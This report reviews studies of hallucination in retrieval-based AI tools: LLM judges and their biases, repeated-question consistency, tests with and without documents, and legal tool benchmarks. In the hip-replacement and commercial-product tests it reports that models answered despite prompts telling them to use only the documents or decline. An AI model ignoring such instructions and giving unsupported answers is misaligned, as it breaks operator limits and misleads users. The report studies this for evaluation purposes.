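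Most research on bias concerns judges that compare two answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) changed details that should not affect a judge's verdict and counted how often the verdict changed. They then subtracted the changes that occur when a judge sees the same prompt twice. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for two judges from 2024, but at most 6 in 100 for five judges from 2026.

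The judges still have other weaknesses. Given two correct answers, the 2026 judges picked the clearer one 94% to 98% of the time. This fell to between 77% and 84% when the researchers padded one answer or rewrote it in an emotional tone. Adding an invented citation to the better answer also made the judges less likely to pick it, though marking an answer down for a fake citation may be sensible.

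Judges may also favour answers from their own model. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found this bias in judges that read images, while *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that judges' preferences varied and did not always favour their own model family. The Luxembourg team used versions of GPT-4 to write the questions and to run RefChecker when they tested it. GPT-4 was also one of the models under test, so this bias could have affected the results.

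Using several AI models as judges helps less than one might expect, because they may agree on the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

To find out whether a judge is good enough, researchers have people grade a sample of the same answers. The simplest measure is the share of cases in which judge and person agree, but this can mislead. If 95% of a tool's answers are right, a judge that approves everything agrees with a perfect human grader 95% of the time and never catches an error. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

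κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The judge that approves everything scores 0.

In the industrial audit, an LLM judge and the human reviewers both found a hallucination in 141 records and both found none in 35. They disagreed on the other 48, so they agreed on 176 of 224, or 78.6%. The judge flagged 79.0% of all records and the reviewers flagged 68.3%. Two graders who flagged records at random at those rates would both flag 54.0% and both pass 6.7%, so they would agree on 60.6%. Kappa is therefore (0.786 − 0.606) / (1 − 0.606), or about 0.46. The judge was weakest when an agent referred to something that did not exist or had never happened, such as an earlier result. It missed 14 of the 17 such cases that the reviewers had marked, and 17 of the 21 cases of faulty reasoning.

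A judge and human markers can also give similar average marks while disagreeing about individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, the average mark for groundedness was 1.67 from the judge and 1.63 from humans, but kappa was 0.40. For correctness, the judge's average was higher, at 1.44 against 1.24, and kappa was 0.14. The judge could compare the answer with the retrieved passages, but a passage doesn't always show whether a rule is still in force.

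Results are better in some fields. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews ten studies with kappas between 0.59 and 0.88. But one judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts and 0.24 on concepts that researchers had altered. A judge that does well on routine answers may therefore still miss unusual errors.

People also disagree with each other, which limits how high an LLM judge can be expected to score. In *NormasTCU* (2026), human graders rated how relevant Brazilian documents were to a search, and pairs of them reached kappas of 0.55 to 0.73. LLM judges agreed more with each other (0.63 to 0.91) than with people (0.32 to 0.53).

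A judge can also be consistent and still be biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*. One of the most consistent, the small model Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 out of 1 for reliability on repeated runs. But when it was given each pair of answers in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge.

Even a good judge may not be precise enough to measure the error rate of a tool that makes few errors. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), the judge Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one human annotator on 90.2% of claims and with another on 95.0%. The samples contained equal numbers of claims that it had accepted and rejected, so its rate of disagreement on everyday claims may differ. Still, disagreement of 5% to 10% is far larger than a claim-level rate of 1.5%. Another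 judge, GPT-5.2, rejected 12 of 102 claims that one annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. Anyone comparing two published rates therefore needs to know which judge produced each one and how well that judge agreed with people. The section on independent tests describes such a check for a challenge on the EU AI Act. Detectors, which flag doubtful answers while a tool is in use, need similar checks and should be used alongside expert review.

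### Asking the same question again

A language model can give different answers to the same question. The systems in the Luxembourg study answered each question once, so the results don't show whether the same 30 GDPR answers would fail on a second run.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of reliability for 18 models. The Google team wrote 136 groups of four easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions in a group need the same skill but differ in details such as names, clause order or image layout. Each model answered every question six times.

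The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. A stricter measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly on each of four tries, which requires 16 correct answers. On that measure, the five models averaged 86%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%.

If the 16 answers had failed independently, the average would have been only about 60%, since 0.969^16 ≈ 0.60. As with the claims in the Luxembourg answers, the errors cluster. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Repeating a question can expose the second kind of error, but only someone who knows the right answer will notice an error that the model makes every time.

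Changing the question reveals more than repeating it. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8% of single questions correctly on all four tries. If failures on the four variants in a group were unrelated, it would answer every variant correctly on every try in 77.4% of groups (0.938^4). It did so in 80.5%, only slightly more, so success on one version was weak evidence that the model would always succeed on a close variant.

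A small difference between models on a single try can also become large when every repeated answer has to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right. Refusals to answer accounted for 4.4 points of that gap.

The test does not give an error rate for a staff-facing tool, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, more than half of the questions include an image, and the models had no documents to search. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers. An LLM graded the answers. A second model found that only about 3% of the answers marked wrong might have been acceptable, but it did not recheck those marked right.

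However, the method suits a bank well, because different clerks will ask about the early-repayment fee in different words, and each customer should be charged the same amount. The bank can put each test question to the tool in several wordings, several times each, and report both the average and the share of questions that the tool always answers correctly.

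## Controlled tests with and without retrieved documents

The most direct way to measure the effect of retrieval is to ask the same model the same questions with and without the retrieved documents. If nothing else changes, any difference between the two sets of answers is due to the documents.

How much retrieval improves a model's answers depends on the search and on what the model could already answer correctly without it. Almost any retrieval will improve answers about a bank's own fees, which a model could otherwise get right only by chance. It may help less with a well-known medical guideline, because the model may already answer most of those questions correctly. Many tests also change something besides the documents, such as the prompt or the questions, which makes their results harder to interpret.

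### A cancer guideline and five models

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, tested five models on the German guideline for mouth cancer. Specialists wrote 50 questions and took the reference answers from the guideline. Some questions ask for a fact, some ask how strongly the guideline recommends a treatment, and a few describe a patient. Each model answered first without retrieved text, then with five passages retrieved from the guideline's 156 pages.

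An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with the reference answer. It flagged an answer if any claim contradicted the reference or established medical knowledge, or contained invented details. It also rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

| Model | Flagged answers, no documents | Flagged answers, with documents | Accuracy, no documents | Accuracy, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
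| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% | 4.18 | 4.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% | 4.08 | 4.44 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% | 3.62 | 4.34 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% | 3.52 | 4.38 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% | 3.40 | 4.34 |
| All five | 42% | 4% | 3.76 | 4.40 |

Hallucinations fell sharply in every model when retrieved documents were provided, from 106 of 250 answers to 10 across all models. Accuracy rose clearly only in the three weaker models. The small gains for GPT-5 and DeepSeek could be due to chance, although the accuracy scale stops at 5, which left both models little room to improve. Without documents, GPT-5 scored 4.18 for accuracy but still hallucinated in 28% of its answers, so a mostly correct answer can contain an invented detail.

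The prompt may account for some of the fall. It included an instruction to give the official grade of each recommendation where possible, and a model without the guideline has to recall that grade or make it up. Retrieval also shortened the average answer from 484 words to 264, and shorter answers contain fewer statements that could be wrong, as in the Luxembourg study. But length explains only a little of the result, because Vollmer and colleagues adjusted for it and still found that retrieval cut the odds of a hallucination by about 94%.

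The human grades may be biased. Three surgeons rated the answers without being told which ones came from a model with the guideline, and software had removed the citations, but when asked to guess, they were right 98.5% of the time. If they expected those answers to be better, they may have graded them more generously. The LLM judge was also blinded, but the evidence that it grades well is its agreement with these same surgeons, so it may share their bias, as the study acknowledges.

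An earlier round of grading gave very different results. The surgeons flagged hallucinations in 7.3% of answers from a custom version of GPT-5 with the guideline, but in only 1.3% from Mistral, 4.0% from DeepSeek and 5.3% from Qwen3, none of which had any documents. These are different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval, and Vollmer and colleagues regard the later figures as replacing the earlier ones. However, both rounds used similar definitions of hallucination, yet the judge later flagged 36% of Mistral's answers, compared with the surgeons' 1.3%. The fall from 42% to 4% is therefore good evidence that retrieval helped, but weaker evidence that either figure is accurate.

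The search logs, which do not depend on anyone's judgement of the answers, show that the search found 92% of the guideline sections it needed. When the researchers gave DeepSeek the right section directly, its accuracy rose from 4.44 to 4.96 and the judge flagged none of its answers, so a better search would have helped further. The main result also held on 25 new questions (32% to 1%) and on 20 questions about a different guideline from the same specialty (40% to 4%).

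### Patients' questions before a hip replacement

*Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* (Donner, Knauer and colleagues, 2025) studied GPT-4o at the Charité hospital in Berlin in 2024, where doctors used it to answer patients' questions before hip replacements. A doctor typed in each question, read the answer aloud and corrected any errors before the session ended. For the first 12 patients, GPT-4o relied only on its training. For the next 12, it also had an internal hospital document about the operation and the care around it.

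Doctors found hallucinations in 15 of the 39 answers generated without the document (38%) and in 5 of the 52 generated with it (10%). In 4 of those 5 cases, the document did not contain the information the patient wanted. The prompt had told the model to use only the document, but the model answered anyway. These false acceptances suggest that telling a model to use only the documents is weak protection when the documents lack the answer. The hospital later used the errors to improve the document.

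This comparison is less clean than the German guideline test. The two groups had different patients, who asked different questions, and only one group's prompt mentioned the document. Answers averaged 283 words without the document and 91 with it. Doctors rated two of the 5 hallucinations that remained with the document as alarming, their most serious grade, compared with one of the 15 without it. These numbers are too small to show that retrieval fails to remove the worst errors, but a 75% fall in errors doesn't necessarily mean that harm fell as much.

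Retrieval may also have made the answers more consistent. When patients asked how long they would stay in hospital, the model without the document once answered 3 to 7 days and once 5 to 10. With the document, it always gave the hospital's figure of 4 to 7 days.

### A test in which retrieval did not clearly help

Some patients need antibiotics before dental work because it can let bacteria into the blood and cause endocarditis, a dangerous heart infection. Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, tested models on 28 true-or-false questions about the American guideline for this use of antibiotics. Later papers cite the study as evidence that retrieval can do harm. For example, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* that retrieval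 reduced the accuracy of two of the three models compared.

The study shows no clear benefit from retrieval, but it doesn't show harm either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower with the guideline than without it, but neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4o scored 78.6% both ways. When the prompt began with "You are an experienced dentist", Gemini scored higher with retrieval and only Claude scored lower, but these differences could also be due to chance. The scores without retrieval came from the team's earlier study, and the companies may have updated the models in between.

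Rewthamrongsris and colleagues suggest two reasons. Large models had probably learned this well-known guideline in training, so retrieval could add less. Much of the guideline's key information, such as drug regimens, is also in tables, which a search over pieces of about 1,000 characters may handle badly. A bank that keeps its fees in tables could have the same problem.

The grading may also have affected the scores. The researchers marked refusals and expressions of uncertainty as wrong, which favours guessing, especially on true-or-false questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 42.1% with retrieval, worse than random guessing, so refusals probably lowered some scores. The accuracy figures cannot confirm this because they combine refusals with wrong answers. In *Re*, a letter to the journal, Mourão and Juliasse (2026) add that some errors are more serious than others. Withholding antibiotics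 from a patient with an artificial heart valve is far worse than giving them to someone who does not need them.

In the same study, five dental students and five postgraduates answered the questions alone and, at least a month later, with help from DeepSeek Reasoner and the guideline. The students' average score fell from 82.9% to 79.3% and the postgraduates' rose from 85.0% to 86.4%, but both changes could be due to chance. Both groups took about 70% longer with help. The model alone scored 83.6%, about the same as the participants did unaided, so they had little to gain from it unless they could tell which of its answers were right.

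### Supplying the right law

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) comes close to testing whether false statements would disappear if a search always found the right passages. Three models answered 21 essay questions. One prompt contained sample answers from past examinations, and another contained the same samples plus the relevant statutes, which a legally trained researcher chose by hand. A law graduate then checked every law and court decision that the models mentioned.

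With the statutes, the share of false references fell from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus, from 30.8% to 22.8% for o3, and from 11.5% to 10.2% for GPT-4o. For all three models together, it fell from 24.3% to 15.0%. These are shares of individual references, so they are closer to a claim-level rate than an answer-level rate. Even with the statutes, o3 averaged six false references per essay.

The supplied material contained statutes but no court decisions. Across all the essays, including some written without sample answers, 66.9% of the court decisions mentioned were false, compared with 14.8% of the laws. A staff tool that searches only some of the sources needed to answer a question could make similar errors.

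Legal experts also commented on some of the essays. They complained about missing or wrong statutes in 11 of 32 essays written without the statutes and 6 of 36 written with them. They complained about poor application of the law to the facts at nearly the same rate in both groups (10 of 32 and 10 of 36). All three models are now old, and newer ones reason better, but the result fits the limit described in the theory section, that a model can have the right rule and still misapply it.

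### When the passages do not contain the answer

A passage can be about the right subject and still not answer the question. If the search returns "Early-repayment fees depend on the type of loan," that sentence is relevant to the clerk's question but is not sufficient context. Joren and colleagues give the example of someone asking which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

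Software can judge whether the context is sufficient without knowing the right answer. In the same study, Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. A bank could use such a rater to estimate how often its search finds sufficient context, but would need to correct for the rater's errors. If 90% of questions have sufficient context and the rater is wrong 7% of the time in both directions, it will label about 84% of questions sufficient, and more than a third of those it labels insufficient will actually have sufficient context.

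Joren and colleagues sorted models' answers by whether the context was sufficient to answer the question. With sufficient context, the larger models of 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5) usually answered well, while two smaller ones often hallucinated or abstained. Without sufficient context, the larger models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Insufficient context was common, affecting 55.4% of one set of questions that require combining several facts.

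The best models were still right on 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context, partly because they could combine an incomplete passage with what they had learned in training. A tool that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would lose these correct answers. That loss matters for questions about public facts. It is probably small for questions about a bank's own fees, because the model is unlikely to have learned the missing information in training and the clerk could not check it anyway.

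The test of three commercial products cited in the section on theory shows how such tools behave when the documents don't contain the answer. Do Rosario and colleagues, who work for the maker of one of the products, CustomGPT.ai, took 1,000 short factual questions and collected one web page to answer each. They later discovered that 18 of the pages did not contain the answer, but kept those questions to see whether the products would abstain. Each product was asked every question three times, which gives 54 trials with a missing answer for each product.

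| Product and model | Answered anyway (of 54) | Wrong answers among these | Abstentions on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 3 | 11.1% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 | 12 | 6 | 3.3% |
| Google, Gemini 3 Flash | 53 | 20 | 0.2% |

The 9 and 12 are too close to rank CustomGPT.ai above OpenAI, but Google's product clearly behaved differently, answering almost every time even though its prompt told it to decline when the documents lacked the answer. OpenAI's product had the same instruction. CustomGPT.ai's product lacked it because of an oversight, but still abstained most often. The authors' employer has an interest in a test that rewards abstention, but its product came last of the three on the study's overall score, which deducts four points for each wrong answer.

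CustomGPT.ai's product also abstained in about 10% of trials in which the collection contained the answer. In most of these (258 of 289), it returned no sources, so the search probably failed, rather than the model being too cautious.

The study also compares GPT-5.4 with and without documents. Without them, the model answered 28.6% of the questions correctly and about 55% wrongly. In OpenAI's product, where it could search the collection, it answered 94.8% correctly and about 2% wrongly. The questions are obscure trivia, chosen to be hard to answer from memory, so the comparison shows retrieval at its best.

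When CustomGPT.ai's product gave a wrong answer to a question that the collection covered, it cited sources 98% of the time. Google's product had retrieved passages for all of its wrong answers to such questions. For a clerk, a link is therefore very weak evidence that the answer is right.

### Ten questions into a conversation

Most tests use a fresh session for each question, but a clerk may keep the same chat open all morning. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in clinical practice*, tested how this affects a tool at the Asan Medical Center in Seoul. The tool used GPT-5 mini to answer from a European guideline on heart disease. They asked it one question, about drugs to prevent blood clots after bypass surgery, 100 times at each of several points in a simulated conversation.

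An LLM judge flagged 5 of the 100 answers as hallucinations when the conversation had no earlier exchanges, and 40 when it had ten on related topics. The rate stayed between 37% and 44% up to 50 exchanges. The test did not cover conversations with one to nine earlier exchanges, so the rate may start to rise after only a few.

Jung and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the search, which used the earlier conversation as well as the new question. In their example, the tool at first retrieved the recommendation for patients after bypass surgery. Ten exchanges later, the same question brought up passages about patients with stents, a different treatment.

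The 40% measures how often GPT-5, acting as the judge, found that the retrieved passages did not support an answer, not how often the medical advice was false. A true statement counted as a hallucination if the search had missed its source. In the published example, the answer gave the right aspirin dose, but GPT-5 flagged it because two recommendation grades did not appear in the passages. The researchers describe one of those grades as incorrect.

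The test also used only one question and one simulated conversation. A hundred repetitions show how often that question leads to a failure, but not how many other questions would. The result is best read as proof that a tool can pass a test of single questions and then become unreliable in a conversation.

The proposed remedy is to search using only the latest question. This would have worked here because the question was complete, but it would not work if a clerk followed up with "And if there are only eight months left?", leaving out the loan and the fee. The system would first have to rewrite the follow-up as a full question. Starting a new chat for each customer is a simpler precaution and also keeps one customer's details out of another's search.

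### Grounded answers from poor passages

A tool can score well for groundedness even if its search works badly. *FactoryLLM* (Pulse, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on 30 maintenance questions about a self-driving factory vehicle and its control software. Every question required information from both manuals, which total about 600 pages. The search supplied ten passages for each question, and automatic graders scored the results from 0 to 1.

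Only about half of the retrieved passages were relevant (0.46 to 0.51), and for six questions the average was below 0.20. But the answers scored 0.88 to 0.95 for groundedness, so Pulse and colleagues conclude that the system effectively prevents hallucination.

Their other figures do not support such a strong conclusion. A stricter grader, which checks each claim separately, scored the answers 0.62 to 0.72, so roughly a third of the claims lacked support in the passages. Neither grader could check whether an answer was correct, because the test had no reference answers and no human graders. An answer supported by the passages can still be wrong, as with the 2% fee from the bank's old manual.

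One example shows how a grounded answer can fall short. The question was which port a set of laser sensors connects to and which software parameter handles their data. As the paper describes it, the answer gives a port and the menu path to a safety procedure. Both come from the manuals, but the second is a procedure rather than the requested parameter, so a technician might still not know what to set.

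Irrelevant passages do not necessarily cause errors, as long as the search also returns the right one. The study reports that the search found most of the necessary information (0.76 to 0.89). However, it defines this measure by comparison with a reference answer, and it had no reference answers, so these scores are hard to interpret.

### When retrieval works, and why tests can flatter it

*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026) reviewed 44 studies published up to April 2025, 18 of which examined retrieval, and reports that retrieval reduced hallucinations by 30% to 50%. The German guideline test found a fall of about 90%, and the Japanese examination a fall of 38%. Some of this variation arises because the studies count different things, but the tests suggest that retrieval helps most when the answer is a specific fact that the model does not already know and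 that is written down in one place where the search can find it. Retrieval helps less with questions that require applying several rules to a case. When the answer is missing from the documents, the result depends almost entirely on whether the tool declines to answer.

Looking up a fee in a lending manual is close to the ideal case, but the test collections were tidier than a bank's. The German researchers used one edition of one guideline, the Berlin hospital prepared a document for its hip patients, and Do Rosario and colleagues collected a page for every question. None of them tested a collection that contained both an old and a new edition of the same document. The German test also took its reference answers from the guideline that the models were reading, so a model that repeated an outdated recommendation from it would have received full marks.

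Questions written from a document also make retrieval look better because they tend to share the document's wording, which makes the right passage easier to find, and because nearly all of them have an answer. Yuan and colleagues measured a related effect in software that predicts where in the brain a seizure began by looking up similar past cases. A simple lookup scored 55.7 out of 100 when the same description could appear in both the test cases and the stored cases, and 50.4 when the researchers kept identical descriptions in the same group.

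The share of questions with no answer in the documents has a large effect too. It was only 1.8% in the test of commercial products, where Google's product gave a wrong answer in 20 of the 54 trials with a missing answer, or 37%. If 10% of a bank's questions had no answer in its documents, the same rate would produce wrong answers to 3.7% of all questions, before counting errors on the other 90%. If training could never supply the right answer, as with a bank's private rules, the figure would be close to 10%.

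Small tests also add uncertainty. DeepSeek made no flagged errors on 50 questions when given the right section of the guideline, but a model with a true error rate of 6% would answer 50 questions without an error about one time in twenty. Basu and Huynh found that small test sets and a lack of clinical validation were common weaknesses, and rated only 11 of the 44 studies high quality.

A bank can avoid most of these problems by testing the tool on its full document store, including old editions, with questions that clerks have asked. Some questions should have no answer in the documents, and some should come late in a conversation. The bank should also compare the tool with a group of clerks who answer the same questions using the manual and an ordinary search box. Outperforming a model without the manual proves little, because nobody would give clerks such a model. Mourão and Juliasse make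 this point about the dental trial, which had no group that used the guideline without a model.

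## Independent tests of commercial tools

A laboratory test can hold everything fixed except the documents, but an organisation that buys a tool gets a finished product and usually can't see how its search, model and prompt work, so it needs tests of the product as sold. Some of the best-documented tests concern law. A team led from Stanford University tested LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products in 2024, the evaluation company Vals AI tested four products in 2025, and the German company regenold ran a challenge on the EU's AI Act in 2026. All three used questions about public law rather than a firm's internal documents.

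### Three legal research tools in 2024

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations for its AI tool, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". To check such claims, Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not later pick questions the tools got wrong.

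Eighty questions covered general legal research, including some from bar examination courses. Another 70 had answers that depended on the court or the date, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. One of the false-premise questions asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels.

The researchers graded every answer by hand. They labeled an answer hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without a source. They labeled the rest accurate. Another grader, working only from the written rules, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original label on 85.4% of them (a kappa of 0.77).

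| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows a difference between two products with similar overall hallucination rates. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI overall, but only because it left so many questions without a complete answer. It searches practice guides written by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, which often lack the case or statute needed to answer a question. When the two Thomson Reuters products did respond, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than those of GPT-4 without any documents.

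The products also failed for different reasons. The researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved, and used them to infer the causes of each hallucination. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61% respectively. Westlaw often found a relevant case but misread it, several times reporting the opposite of what the court had decided. Its answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

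Several errors involved law that was no longer in force. Lexis+ AI presented the rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that had overruled it. A lawyer who opened the cited case would find the error. Westlaw sometimes stated an overruled rule with no citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out cases marked as overruled. If so, a filter meant to exclude overruled cases also removes the reader's best chance of noticing that the answer relies on one.

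The range of 17% to 33% comes from difficult questions, which the researchers chose to test whether retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination, as the advertising suggested. They found that it had not. The range is often quoted as the error rate of legal AI, but the researchers did not present it as an estimate for everyday questions. The products have also changed since the study, so the rates are out of date.

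### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study included only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, and left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The legal technology site LawSites reported strong objections to this. Thomson Reuters said that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for searching cases and statutes. The "nearly zero" remark quoted in the study was about the Westlaw tool. Greg Lambert, a law firm's head of knowledge services, tried one of the study's published examples in Westlaw, a question about why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the case that legalised same-sex marriage. Westlaw's answer correctly pointed out that she did not dissent, which Ask Practical Law AI's answer had not done.

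The researchers replied that they had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times and that Thomson Reuters had refused. The company then granted access, and they tested the tool with the same questions. The results supported part of the objection. Westlaw gave about twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, so the first version had understated how useful the company's main research tool was. But Westlaw also hallucinated about twice as often.

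LexisNexis told LawSites that its own analysis showed a much lower hallucination rate, and that it had released an improved version in late April 2024, after the test. The second point is fair, and the published paper states that its results do not cover the newer version.

The disagreement over rates is partly about definitions, since a tool that almost never invents cases can still misdescribe real ones a third of the time. LexisNexis promises that a linked citation leads to a real document, and the link to *Lopez* does. The Thomson Reuters executive, in the same interview, spoke of rarely seeing "a made-up case name or a made-up statute".

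### How the tools compare with lawyers

Both of Vals AI's legal studies also tested people on the same work, which makes the tools' error rates easier to judge. In the first, from February 2025, Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel scored 89.6% on questions about documents, compared with 70.1% for lawyers (Vals AI, *CoCounsel*, 2025). The lawyers did slightly better at drawing up chronologies, scoring 80.2% to CoCounsel's 78%.

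The second study, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, appeared in October 2025 and covered only legal research. Law firms including Reed Smith, Paul Hastings and Paul Weiss helped write 200 questions on US law, with model answers. Vals AI put the questions to three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT with web search. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions using any tools except generative AI. They took about 23 minutes per question, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

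At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who had produced it. The total score was weighted 50% for accuracy, 40% for authoritativeness (the quality of the cited sources) and 10% for appropriateness (whether the answer was clear enough to send to a client).

| | Accuracy | Authoritativeness | Appropriateness | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counsel Stack | 81% | 77% | 71% | 78% |
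| Alexi | 80% | 75% | 70% | 77% |
| Lawyers | 71% | 68% | 60% | 69% |

Specialist products had no real advantage in accuracy, with Midpage scoring 79% and ChatGPT 80%. They did better than ChatGPT on sources, where ChatGPT scored 70%.

Graders gave each answer from 0 to 3 points, so an accuracy of 80% means an average of 2.4 points, not that four answers in five were right. A product could reach 80% by answering 80% of the questions perfectly and the rest wrongly, or by answering 40% perfectly and 60% with small errors or omissions but no wrong conclusions. The published average does not distinguish between these two products, which would be very different tools for a bank.

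It also hides how the lawyers lost points. They received fewer zeros than the AI products, so they were less often completely wrong or silent. Vals AI suggests that they wrote short, direct answers and lost marks for leaving out parts of the model answer. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organisations, the lawyers scored 18% because they did not explain the exceptions, while the AI products scored between 80% and 100%. The lawyers did better on a question about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker. They recognised that it concerned securities and scored 100%. Some of the AI products took it to be about real estate, and their scores ranged from 3% to 80%.

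The lawyers may also have had little reason to try their hardest. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) points out that no supervising partner sent their work back for improvement, as one might in a firm. The report's figures for individual questions also seem inconsistent with its overall scores. It states that the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by an average of 9 points where they were ahead. These figures imply an overall AI lead of about 21 points, but the actual lead was about 7, so the overall scores are the safer guide.

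Two features of the test made the products look better. Each question came with a hint about where to look, such as "Search federal case law", which a lawyer's real question might not include. The test also gave zero for both missing and wrong answers, which rewards guessing, as the section on theory explains. ChatGPT sometimes earned partial credit by answering from memory after reporting that it could not find a source, but a bank might prefer a tool that gave no answer in that case.

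The study also did not test research for court filings, where invented cases have caused lawyers the most public trouble. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is also its customer, although blind grading by outsiders limits how much this could have affected the results.

### The missing market leaders

The October results do not cover Thomson Reuters or LexisNexis, the companies whose tools most US lawyers use. Neither opted in, and neither gave LawSites a reason. vLex, another large provider, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the study was not designed for enterprise tools.

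Vals AI allows any vendor to withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that LexisNexis withdrew from the first study after Vals AI had evaluated its tool. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that vendors who had signed up for legal research in that study dropped out when it became a separate one. According to Artificial Lawyer, at least one big company took the October test and then did not want its results shown. The site does not name the company, though vLex's account of its own withdrawal would fit.

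Vendors may withhold results for reasons other than a poor score. Artificial Lawyer notes that they complain about the delay between test and publication, which was three months in this case, and that a famous brand has more to lose from finishing one point behind a start-up than it has to gain from winning. A small company has more to gain than to lose. Alexi, for example, advertised its result with the line "many chose not to be tested".

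Vals AI appears not to have published a 2026 edition. In late November 2026, its page on one of the products, *Alexi* (2025), still showed the October 2025 scores. The company also keeps a current legal leaderboard, *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026), which compared 149 models in October 2026 and ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 88.56%. The leaderboard tests the underlying models on legal reasoning tasks and does not measure how well a commercial product searches for the law.

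### The EU AI Act challenge of 2026

The most recent of the three tests compared tools built for regulatory work with a general model using a simple search. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) describes a set of 110 questions on the AI Act. Each question has up to five criteria that a correct answer must meet, and most also have a list of provisions the answer should cite. Four companies and a university lab entered purpose-built assistants without seeing the questions.

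The organisers ran three off-the-shelf systems for comparison: GPT-5.5 with web search, an unnamed search-based model from early 2025, and GPT-5.5 with basic RAG. The RAG system gave the model five excerpts from the Act and used mostly default settings.

The organisers tested every system in two modes. In the easy mode, the system simply answered the question. In the hard mode, the question followed a scripted nine-turn conversation. After the system answered, a simulated user objected that the answer might contain hallucinations and asked again, and only the second answer counted. The table shows strict correctness (the share of questions whose answers met every criterion) and the share of expected provisions that the system cited exactly.

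| System | Strict correctness, easy mode | Strict correctness, after pushback | Exact provisions cited, easy mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 90.3% | 87.0% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with basic RAG | 89.4% | 89.1% | 90.5% |
| Pharos Labs | 89.1% | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1% | 84.8% | 89.7% |
| Antifragile AI | 81.2% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Anonymous company | 80.6% | 85.2% | 67.7% |
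| Unnamed search-based model | 70.9% | 76.7% | 53.6% |
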